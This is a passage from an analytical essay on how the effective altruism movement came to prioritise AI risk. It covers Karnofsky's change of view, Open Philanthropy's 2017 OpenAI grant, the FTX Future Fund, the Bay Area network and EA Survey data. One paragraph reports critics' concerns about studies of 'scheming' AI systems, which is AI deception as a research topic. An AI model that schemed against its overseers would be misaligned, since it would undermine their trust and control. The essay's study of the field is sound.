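Karnofsky used to put great weight on this kind of feedback, but studying the history of philanthropy changed his view. His staff looked at 100 claimed successes, and many seemed to have involved less trial and error than he expected. The list left out failures, but Karnofsky argued that a few of the biggest foundations accounted for too many of the successes for luck to explain them all. That is some evidence that unmeasurable projects can work, but it doesn't show which ones will. Kaufman partly changed his mind too. In 2022 he wrote that finding out what could be done about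 neglected risks had been worth paying for, and that others had done it.

A harder problem is what philosophers call cluelessness. The long-run effects of an action may be enormous, and nobody may be able to tell whether they are good or bad. Suppose that a million-dollar grant will shift the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, with a 51% chance of lowering it and a 49% chance of raising it. The expected reduction in risk is 2 in 100 trillion, which matches the malaria nets if 10^16 future people count. If the odds are reversed, the same grant does as much expected harm as 200 deaths. The worry is realistic. In 2012, Karnofsky thought that the main organisation working on AI risk would most likely make no difference, but that any difference it did make would be for the worse.

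Longtermists can reply that malaria nets have long-run effects too. On MacAskill's LessWrong thread, a reader worried that people saved from malaria would go on to eat factory-farmed meat. MacAskill answered that most of the good in saving a life comes from speeding up technological progress very slightly. He guessed that this effect was about a thousand times as large as the benefit to the person saved, and that the harm to animals was perhaps ten times as large. Another commenter asked how faster progress would affect existential risk, and MacAskill agreed that this needed more analysis. So a donor who takes the distant future seriously may be clueless about malaria nets as well. A donor who prefers nets can avoid this problem by ignoring very distant effects, but must then also ignore the 10^16 future people.

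Someone who expects dangerous AI soon has little need to count future people to justify spending money on preventing it. If there is a 10% chance of AI powerful enough to cause extinction within 20 years, and a 10% chance that it then does, the expected loss is 80 million of the people alive today. At $5,000 a life, preventing that would be worth $400 billion. People can then disagree about how likely the disaster is, how soon it might come and whether money can do anything to prevent it. These questions are hard, but evidence can bear on them, and a donor can get the answers wrong. This is therefore a better argument than the one based on 10^16 future people, even though it produces a much smaller number.

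### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* and summarised it in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016). He had inferred from most experts' lack of interest in the Singularity Institute's arguments that they had strong objections they had not bothered to publish. His best guess had been that these objections resembled his own point about tools and agents.

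He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues either took no interest in the danger or did not want to look unserious by discussing it, but they did not report any particular reason for thinking it unreal. In January 2014, his staff began reviewing the subject, and he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a broader category than existential risks because it includes disasters that humanity would survive. He called this "the right answer" in the transcript, published as *conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), which suggests that the huge numbers of future people were not what attracted him.

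Later in 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines might overtake humans and what could go wrong. Karnofsky, who had skimmed it before publication, thought it made much the same case as the Singularity Institute, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it attracted a lot of favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning a machine's values with human ones was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools.

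Karnofsky's staff paused their review to wait for a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people worried about the long-term danger. Karnofsky thought the open letter that followed was worded too broadly to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the conference persuaded him that the experts had no devastating objection left to raise. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to Open Philanthropy, which later added its own money. GiveWell warned readers of the review, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, that it had not vetted the work as thoroughly as its charity recommendations.

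Developments in AI also weakened the case for tools. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can, and Karnofsky came to think this might make agents easier to build than tools. He had also assumed that people could inspect a program's reasoning, but deep learning made that extremely hard.

This history appears to count against the origin claim. Karnofsky encountered the argument in 2007, found its proponents interesting and attended one of their Summits, but still turned them down for years. By his own account, he changed his mind mainly because of how outsiders reacted to a book.

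Karnofsky's social circle had also changed. By 2016, he was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had also come to work for him. Karnofsky himself raised the question of whether this change had influenced him and called it a "relatively minor" factor, though people are not very good judges of what influences them. His account is also somewhat circular, since he came to trust the community more partly because it had been early on AI, and he took its arguments about AI more seriously partly because he trusted it more.

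He also concluded more generally that he should no longer treat a lack of expert endorsement as strong evidence against an idea. He thought that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He may have been right about both, but a funder who believes these things will find it harder to learn from outsiders who disagree.

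### The 2015 conference at Google

In the summer of 2015, effective altruists held a conference on Google's campus in California. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who sympathised with the movement's aims, wrote in Vox that he came away worried. He wrote that the movement had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty but was increasingly about funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. He reported that several attendees had called poverty a rounding error by comparison.

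Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that the movement "remains a big tent". People focused on AI were a minority, they said, and several of its best-known organisations still worked on poverty. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving to education, development and renewable energy, had spoken at the conference just before the panel on AI. The staff also rejected the phrase that had upset Matthews. Dismissing the suffering of poor people was indefensible, they wrote, and even someone who cared mostly about the distant future should want less poverty, because healthier people become better educated and more productive. They admitted there was some truth in his complaint that the movement was self-congratulatory.

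The reply dealt with how many members worked on AI in 2015, but Matthews was writing about where the movement was heading. He turned out to be right, at least about its largest funder. Beckstead's contribution to the reply is also a little awkward, since he had written a dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future, though the final text gave only its two authors' views. The staff's point about long-run benefits does not answer the 10^16 calculation either. Reducing poverty may help the distant future, but someone who accepts those numbers will want to know whether it helps as much as working directly to prevent extinction.

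### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He was concerned with "transformative" AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of this within 20 years at 10% or more, with only moderate confidence, but was much more confident that it was at least 1%.

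He gave his reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but thought that terrorists or tyrants might misuse it, or that a powerful system might pursue the wrong goal and cause a global catastrophe by accident. He did not think such an accident very likely, but he could think of nothing else as likely to change the world so much in that time, with such a gap between the best and worst outcomes. Few funders worked on the problem, and he now believed researchers could make progress on it.

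At first, the main commitment to AI was senior staff time, because few good projects were ready to fund. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* also set out plans for at least $10 million in grants for each of three other areas: criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. So in 2016 AI was not obviously taking money from other causes, though it was taking attention inside the organisation.

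Karnofsky worried openly that he was in an "echo chamber" of effective altruists and close advisers. Daniel Dewey, the staff member assigned full-time to AI, had worked at Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. To get other opinions, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, looking especially for critics, and 25 agreed. Most had not thought much about the danger but seemed broadly supportive, and fewer were strong sceptics than Karnofsky had expected.

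This was a sensible check, and more than many funders would have done, but it was weak because several prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Polite support from someone who has never looked into a question is also weak evidence, particularly when the person asking may soon be awarding grants.

Karnofsky was also wary of publicity. He thought that government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful at the time, and that alarming press coverage might bring it about. In 2016, the movement's largest funder was therefore trying to avoid frightening governments into regulating AI, which critics later accused the movement of doing. That year, 80,000 Hours also ranked AI first on its list of the world's most pressing problems, and it has kept AI at or near the top since.

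### Bait and switch, or persuasion?

Some critics think the shift towards AI risk was a change in how the movement presented itself, though it could look like a sudden change of subject to a donor who had joined for the malaria nets. After four years of reading the movement's online material, Gleiberman analysed 4,836 documents, including 1,197 from three of its forums. She concluded that from the beginning the movement had talked about poverty to the public and new recruits, while its core was committed to AI and existential risk. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* draws on her work and accuses the founders of planning "from day one" to mislead donors and new members.

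Critics' accounts of the movement differ. Crary (2023), writing in *Radical Philosophy*, describes a movement that originally focused on poverty and farm animals before some members took up longtermism. Members mostly agree with her about the order of events, and say that people joined for one cause, heard the arguments for another and changed their minds in public.

Some of the old forum posts are damaging. In 2011, a high-school student on Felicifia said that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours only ever talked about "lives saved". A user called utilitymonster replied that this was exactly right, and that it should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", shorthand for existential risk. Techdirt identifies this user as an influential figure in Giving What We Can. While Beckstead was still writing his dissertation, a commenter on LessWrong reported that senior people in organisations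 like GiveWell and Giving What We Can had described a similar plan, to earn a reputation through successful work on poverty and then use it to support work on existential risk. In 2013, Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only so far as it raised visibility and eventually drew people into "the actual plot". Scott Alexander, an influential blogger who supported AI charities, wrote in 2015 that supporters should be "kind of quiet" about the subject in public.

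These posts show that some influential people knew poverty attracted more recruits and wanted the movement to lead with it for that reason. They are weaker evidence of a plot by the founders. Yudkowsky ran an AI institute, and his wish to use the poverty charities doesn't show that the people who ran them agreed. Karnofsky, who ran the most important one, was meanwhile publicly telling donors to withhold money from Yudkowsky's institute, which would be strange if poverty was only a recruiting tool.

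In June 2012, MacAskill wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk. He approved of this pattern, but it would look the same whether people were being manipulated or just persuaded. Techdirt also quotes his statement on LessWrong that poverty relief "is dwarfed by" work on existential risk, but he made it in brackets at the end of a reply about meat-eating and began it with "if you take the arguments about x-risk seriously".

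Most of LessWrong's readers already knew those arguments, and MacAskill was there to raise money. When one commenter objected that most of the money his organisations moved went to poverty or animals instead of existential risk, he cited the 34% of members who planned to give to existential risk. The LessWrong posts show that he was saying quite different things to different people, emphasising existential risk to those who cared about it and poverty to others, so they are a doubtful guide to what he privately thought most important. Gleiberman contrasts the posts with a 2022 article in which MacAskill said that the thought of helping unknown future people had at first left him cold. Both could be true if he changed his mind between 2009 and 2012, but readers in 2022 might well have imagined a more recent change.

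A gift to the Against Malaria Foundation bought malaria nets, whatever the person who recommended it thought about AI, but a gift to the Centre for Effective Altruism paid for building the movement. On another LessWrong thread, one of the Centre's founders told readers worried about extinction that it was a good investment for them, since many of the people it recruited would go on to give to MIRI or Bostrom's institute, or work there. The founder added that the Centre's staff had been meeting British officials about risks from new technologies, including AI, and that media attention for Giving What We Can, a charity known for fighting poverty, had led to those meetings. The thread was public, but a donor who had joined because of malaria nets probably wouldn't have been reading LessWrong.

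Gleiberman has no doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good. She relied on what they wrote online and did not interview them, which made it easier to find candid remarks but hard to tell how typical they were. Her account fits the Oxford philosophers fairly well, since several of them were interested in existential risk before the movement had a name. It fits GiveWell badly, because Karnofsky published his doubts in 2010 and 2012 and his reasons for dropping them in 2016, which makes his case a very clear example of open persuasion.

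The strongest complaint concerns candour towards newcomers, and many of the people making it are members. Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the movement, wrote in 2017 that much introductory material used examples from global poverty even when its writers gave only to MIRI. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was pleased to find that the core of the movement cared most about the far future, but the gap between that and its public material reminded him of "a conspiracy or a church". Sam Hilton, who had worked on building the community, recalled in 2020 feeling that his careers adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push him towards AI. By 2019, a guide for members on talking to newcomers had a section on preventing "bait and switch". It advised members to mention a wide range of causes early, so that people drawn in by malaria nets would not feel misled when they arrived at an event about something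 else.

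## How the Bay Area became the centre of money and jobs, 2013 to 2022

Newcomers who decided to work on AI risk usually found that most of the jobs were in or near San Francisco. The movement's largest donors were there too, and GiveWell had moved across the country to be near them before it took any interest in funding AI safety.

GiveWell had five full-time staff in a New York office when it met Moskovitz and Tuna in 2011. The couple had recently started a foundation called Good Ventures, and Karnofsky (2012) wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they aimed to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes. Their foundation gave GiveWell's top charities $750,000 in 2011 and $2 million in 2012. GiveWell finished moving to San Francisco in February 2013 and shared an office there with Good Ventures. It wanted to work more closely with the foundation and to test several supporters'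 suggestion that it could reach more major donors there than in New York. AI was not among its reasons. Karnofsky was still advising donors against giving to the Singularity Institute, and OpenAI had not yet been founded.

### How newcomers reached Berkeley

Once a rich funder has settled somewhere, a network can grow around it. The funder has more money than good applicants, so it looks for more people to fund. Career advisers refer candidates, and fellowships bring them to the city. Colleagues become friends in shared offices and houses, then vouch for the next applicants.

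80,000 Hours directed many people to jobs in the Bay Area. In May 2016, it announced that it was moving there too, according to *The SF Bay Area*, a page on the rationalists' Alignment Forum. It later moved to London, but its website continued to direct people to jobs. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the AI safety community, described the site's job board in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. Visitors can sort vacancies by cause, and those listed as reducing the risk from AI have included jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government.

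Someone who took this advice still needed training, which few universities offered. The MATS fellowship (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) brings early-career researchers to Berkeley and pairs them with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy paid for part of it, including a grant of $709,567 so that up to ten mentors and scholars could carry on after the main programme. By late 2025, applications had risen about twentyfold in three years and the admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer is an AI news publication whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.)

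Fellows who stayed on could work in a shared office. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had one in Berkeley, and Constellation, another Berkeley workspace, housed several AI safety organisations. Many people also lived together in group houses, and those ties could keep them in the area after their original reasons for coming no longer applied. Around 2020, when MIRI was seriously considering moving to New Hampshire or the Toronto area, rationalists discussed leaving the Bay Area as a group. One of them found the idea interesting but was probably too attached to a group house to go.

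People relied partly on personal trust where older fields rely on credentials. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that early funders could not judge applicants by specialised degrees or proven successes. A recommendation from a housemate is useful in such a field, but it does not help an equally able stranger. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that he could message people he knew but had to vet "a random person from the internet".

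METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows how closely connected AI companies, non-profits and funders can become over time. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired former staff of Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

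### Misconduct and the cost of complaining

People whose employers, landlords and friends overlap have more to lose by complaining about any of them. In February 2023, Time magazine published accounts from seven women of harassment, coercion or assault by people they had met through effective altruism. One said that an influential man who steered promising students towards jobs had arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview, and that she then found she would be staying in his home. The following month, Bloomberg reported allegations of sexual misconduct from eight women in the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles, who said others had often played down the problem. Bloomberg also described people who had suffered mental breakdowns while preoccupied with fear of AI.

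Neither report could establish whether abuse was more common in these circles than in other young and mostly male professions. The allegations are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But people who feared losing a job or a home if they reported harassment might also have hesitated to tell a grantmaker that his main worry was mistaken. Such silence would make agreement in the community look stronger than it was.

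### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a San Francisco non-profit that Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded in 2015 to build AI for everyone's benefit. Open Philanthropy explained the decision in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017).

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was mainly meant to buy influence. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing the risk. Seven months later it gave MIRI an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

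Open Philanthropy's explanation ended with a list of personal ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it chose OpenAI and DeepMind, a London company, as the AI developers most worth getting close to. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had helped to make that choice. It did say that the existing relationships would help it communicate with OpenAI, as would the San Francisco location it and OpenAI shared.

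In most professions, ties like these would be a reason for Karnofsky to recuse himself. But in 2017 few people both understood machine learning well and worried about catastrophe, and a funder looking for expert advice could hardly avoid the ones at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also took no shares in OpenAI, which became one of the world's most valuable companies, so profit is a poor explanation for the grant. From August 2017, Open Philanthropy generally no longer published relationship disclosures with its grants, and it removed most of the old ones from its website. Outsiders can therefore check this grant for conflicts of interest more easily than most later ones.

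Members of the movement still argue about whether the grant did harm. Campos and Schiff report that critics think it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology, while defenders think OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and the grant at least bought a say in how it treated safety. In a forum thread called *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant, after going back through messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, thought that without the grant OpenAI would probably have raised its next round of money sooner, and saw effectively no chance that it would never have started. Another replied that the important question was whether OpenAI would have achieved enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion before its money ran out. That is the harder question, since OpenAI was already over a year old when it received the grant, and the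 thread did not settle it.

### One dominant funder and the rise and fall of FTX

By 2023, Open Philanthropy had granted $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff, who call it the field's main grantmaker. The OpenAI grant equals about 9% of that sum. Open Philanthropy gave over $205 million more from January 2024 to late 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a more recent funding guide, calls it the biggest funder "by far". Its exact share depends on what counts as AI safety and on whether to include research that AI companies fund themselves.

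Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its share of philanthropic money for AI safety is "concentrated" and hopes that other donors will correct its blind spots. Many of its leading grantees want to get only a minority of their income from any one source, so it has sometimes matched other people's gifts to them. In 2017, Open Philanthropy warned that an organisation with one main funder might become accountable mostly to that funder, and that bad advice from the funder might distort its work. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's income because OpenAI had plenty of other money, but said this was less true of the other AI organisations it supported.

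For much of 2022, the movement had a second large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, the utilitarian from Felicifia, had taken up its idea of earning as much as possible to give it away. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in Berkeley in 2017, and then FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later moved to the Bahamas. In February 2022, FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year on improving the long-term future. Beckstead ran it and MacAskill advised it.

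The fund's money reached well beyond committed members. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the fund paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching. They saw this as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. In September 2022, the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. The prizes suggest that it was open to opinions other than its own, though it would still judge the entries itself.

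FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw deposits that it could not repay. The Future Fund's staff had already resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Organisations that had counted on the fund's money lost it, and the field again depended mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna for funding.

### Ahmed's study of the community

The Future Fund also prompted an academic study of the people it was paying. Ahmed had known members of these circles for years as a graduate student at Berkeley. They were then a close-knit group on the edge of academic life. When FTX's money arrived, she and four colleagues at Princeton began studying how the community sustains itself and wins over outsiders. Their paper, *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in 2024.

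Their method was descriptive. They started from the Future Fund and 80,000 Hours, and examined how members recruit people, share ideas and produce research. In a companion project, described by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they studied the daily work of alignment researchers. They concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk had merged into a single epistemic community. It sustains itself through four channels:

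- Online community-building, through career advice and web forums, brings in recruits and gives them people to talk to.
- Forecasting puts dates and probabilities on advanced AI, which tell members how urgent the work is.
- Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems. Ahmed told Overthink that members post much of this work on forums without peer review and build on one another's results very quickly.
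- Prize competitions offer money for answers to questions that the community has chosen.

Members also take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching people who have never visited the forums.

Some of Ahmed's observations support the origin claim. In 2019, people wearing effective altruism merchandise told her that they did not really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. She has also seen forum posts in which members advised one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. But she found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and someone who joins for the community has not necessarily adopted its beliefs.

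The study does more to explain how the concern spreads than why people accept it. Cancer research also has career advisers, forecasts, papers and prizes, and people don't take these as evidence that cancer researchers hold their beliefs for social reasons. AI safety is more unusual in that a few donors paid for so much of the system and little of the early research went through outside review. The study would have needed a comparison group, such as similar people who never joined, to show whether these things changed anyone's mind.

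*Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the study's description of an epistemic community and calls that community dynamic but insular. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* also uses the description, but traces the fear of machine dominance back to Wiener. A LessWrong user complained that the study's abstract made the main finding hard to identify. The complaint is partly fair, since the abstract mostly lists practices.

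The journal issue had its own insularity problem. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers on power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative or too sweeping about a group of people, and he thought those reviewers were wrong. He may be right, but like-minded scholars who review one another can be suspected of insularity just as like-minded alignment researchers on a forum can.

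### The debate about universities

Academics and alignment researchers once kept their distance from each other. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, compared her colleagues' old suspicion to the feeling people have about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She told Transformer that students now flock to the subject. But in the meantime, the alignment community had set up its own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

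Researchers had practical reasons for staying outside universities. Training a leading model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips, which no university could afford. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and he compared three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Other reasons were weaker. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit to academic venues, some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write academic papers.

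Transformer gives examples of the harm this may do. Academics who study language software complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the inner workings of AI models, keep rediscovering known methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the subject's popularity on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Another group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming" AI systems could repeat the mistakes of research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists saw what they hoped to see. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, all of them members of a close-knit community that expected very powerful AI soon. They still thought the risk was serious enough to deserve better evidence.

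Several readers of Transformer disagreed. One called the criticism "a few years out of date", because training programmes now recruit widely, including through LinkedIn advertisements. Another wrote that most MATS fellows publish at the main academic conferences and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered researchers £15 million, enough for only about half the projects it wanted to support. A third argued that fast-moving fields are always insular and that academic procedure would ruin this one. The first two replies describe real changes, but nearly all of them came after 2022, so they do not answer the criticism of the earlier period. The third does not address the main reason for outside review, which is that people in a fast-moving field can all make the same mistake.

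Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure the problem. He read ten alignment papers and looked for any independent replication, outside audit or external test of each paper's main claim. None of the ten cited one. When a researcher finds no cases among *n* papers, a standard formula puts the upper end of the 95% range at

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

For ten papers this is about 28%, so outside checking could still be fairly common. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not compare them with papers from other branches of AI. A new paper can also rarely cite a replication of itself, because replications come later. He is now expanding the sample to at least 30 papers and adding a second reader. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously, which is some evidence against the view that researchers in the field never doubt their own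 work.

AI companies add a barrier to publishing research that is unrelated to effective altruism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before release, and that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. If commercial pressure distorts the published research, it may make AI look safer than it is.

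### Ordinary clustering or shared belief?

Industries often cluster in a few places. Filmmakers go to Los Angeles because other filmmakers are there, and people who study the safety of a technology have good reason to live near the companies that build it.

This explanation fits the years after 2015 much better than the years before. The Singularity Institute moved to the Bay Area ten years before OpenAI was founded, and GiveWell moved there two years before the founding. The region was already full of technology fortunes, and some of the AI companies later grew out of the network. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first investor, and that Amodei and Christiano attended the dinner where OpenAI began. People who already feared advanced AI had therefore helped create the companies that later attracted safety researchers.

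Even a complete explanation of why people live in the Bay Area would not explain why they worry about AI risk. The two accounts of that worry make different predictions. If people worry because they work close to the technology, engineers in San Francisco with no ties to the community should be about as worried as its members. If they worry because of the community, concern should follow friendships and grants more closely than knowledge of AI, and it should fade when people leave for jobs and friends elsewhere.

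FTX's collapse was almost a test of whether money held the community together. While planning the study in 2022, Ahmed asked her colleagues why the study would still matter if the community had dissolved a year later. In 2024, she told Hendrix that the opposite had happened. This counts against the idea that people were there only for Bankman-Fried's money. But Open Philanthropy kept funding the community, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy, which gave many people with no ties to FTX a reason to think about AI. Nobody can separate the effects of that funding and ChatGPT's release from the effect of the collapse.

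Lightcone's 2023 decision to close its Berkeley office is better evidence that members act on their beliefs even when that means giving something up. The office was one of its main programmes, and Lightcone closed it partly because staff doubted that it was doing good and feared that it might be helping to speed up AI. Members also disagree about what to do. Some want to use AI systems to automate safety research, while others want to halt the development of advanced AI. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts who tried to give their own views rather than defer to others. When the interviewer asked what mistakes the field had made, the answers included insularity and a lack of independent thought. These experts were willing to criticise their field, but all of them already worked on the problem. People who found the basic argument unconvincing would probably have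 chosen other careers and so would not have been interviewed.

Money and friendship therefore explain a good deal about who could work on AI risk full-time, where they lived and which lines of research grew. They explain much less about the first believers, who had little money and came to the idea before the network formed. For later recruits, the most useful evidence would come from comparing people whom MATS narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, asking both groups about AI risk before the decision and again a few years later. If both groups were equally worried throughout, the network would mostly be selecting people who already agreed. If only the accepted group became more worried, life in Berkeley would be changing minds, but researchers would still have to find out how much of the change came from evidence the fellows saw there and how much from the people around them.

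## Where the people, priorities and collaborations are

The concentration claim is easier to test than claims about why people worry, because testing it only requires counting. Effective altruists live across the rich world, and those in Britain rate AI risk at least as highly as those in America. AI safety jobs are more concentrated than effective altruists are, with Britain as a second centre beside the Bay Area. Safety researchers and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own group.

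### Where effective altruists live

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the movement, runs the EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. The United States had the most respondents (34.4%), followed by the United Kingdom (13.5%), Germany and the Netherlands. London had the largest share of any city at 6.7%. The Bay Area had 5.7%, Washington 3.8% and New York 3.3%. Most respondents lived outside the main hubs. The Bay Area's share has fallen since the early surveys, while Washington's has risen.

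Only about one in six American respondents lived in the Bay Area, but the movement is still very concentrated there relative to population. The Bay Area has under 8 million people, about one in a thousand of the world's population, so effective altruists are roughly 60 times as common there as in the world as a whole. The figure for London is about the same.

The gap between rich and poor countries is even larger. Low- and middle-income countries have over four-fifths of the world's people but supplied about 7% of respondents, and about half of those came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. People in poorer countries also debate AI, but often focus on issues other than existential risk. In Latin America, according to *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, the mainstream conversation is about bias, lost jobs, surveillance and dependence on foreign models, and debate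 about existential risk is just beginning.

The critics' description of the movement's social makeup is largely accurate. Men made up 68.8% of respondents and white people 75%, and the median age was 31. Of those who named a university, almost 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. About 70% placed themselves on the political left and 4.5% on the right. The white share has fallen from 88.5% in 2017, but the share of men has hardly changed since 2018. These figures cover the whole movement, including people who give only to malaria charities.

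Nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, so it is impossible to check whether the respondents are typical. Less committed members probably answer less often, and about 40% fewer people took part in 2024 than in 2022. A city's share can also jump when a local organiser urges everyone to respond. The most serious problem for judging the Bay Area is that many people there worry about AI but don't consider themselves effective altruists. A rationalist at an AI company who doesn't identify with the movement, for example, has little reason to fill in the survey. The 5.7% figure may therefore be a poor estimate of where people who fear AI live, even if it is a good estimate of where effective altruists live.

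### What members want the movement to work on

Survey respondents also rated how much priority each cause should get, choosing from five options that ranged from no resources to top priority. In 2024, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one. Respondents could give several causes the top rating, so these groups can overlap. About 70% put each of the two causes at or near the top. Roughly 1,850 people rated causes, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

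In 2015, the year Matthews left the conference at Google worried, global poverty was clearly ahead of AI risk among members' priorities. AI risk has risen steadily since then and is now level with global poverty. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, and members have since moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

How deeply people are involved in the movement predicts their priorities better than their age, gender or ethnicity does. When Rethink Priorities asked members in 2024 to divide up the movement's resources, those who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. The less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. The 2022 survey showed a similar split. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to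 longtermist causes and 13% only to near-term ones, compared with 26% and 31% of less engaged members.

The movement probably both changes its members' minds and keeps those who already agreed. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved to the long-term future or catastrophic risks, so each group made up nearly a quarter of all respondents.

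Such shifts fit the origin claim and the members' own account of open persuasion equally well. The survey also leaves out anyone who disliked the movement's new direction and left, and their departure would raise the average level of worry among the remaining members even if nobody had changed their mind.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that a sample consisting almost entirely of highly engaged members did not favour longtermist causes, contrary to what the EA Survey's results would suggest. Their guesses about the views of the whole community were closer to the EA Survey's results than their own answers were, so some members may overestimate how longtermist their colleagues are.

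The movement's leaders seem to favour AI more than its members do. In a supplementary survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, the average respondent wanted 29.7% of resources to go to global health and development and 23.2% to AI. Elsey and Moss compare this with the views of attendees at a 2019 leaders' forum, who wanted less for global health and more for AI. Global health's estimated share of actual spending in 2019 was larger than either group wanted. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered about four years apart, and AI changed a lot in that time.

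In 2022, 23% of respondents agreed that the effective altruism community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, and 46% disagreed. In 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were more likely than others to reject such deference. Karnofsky had reached a similar view by 2016.

### Is the worry American?

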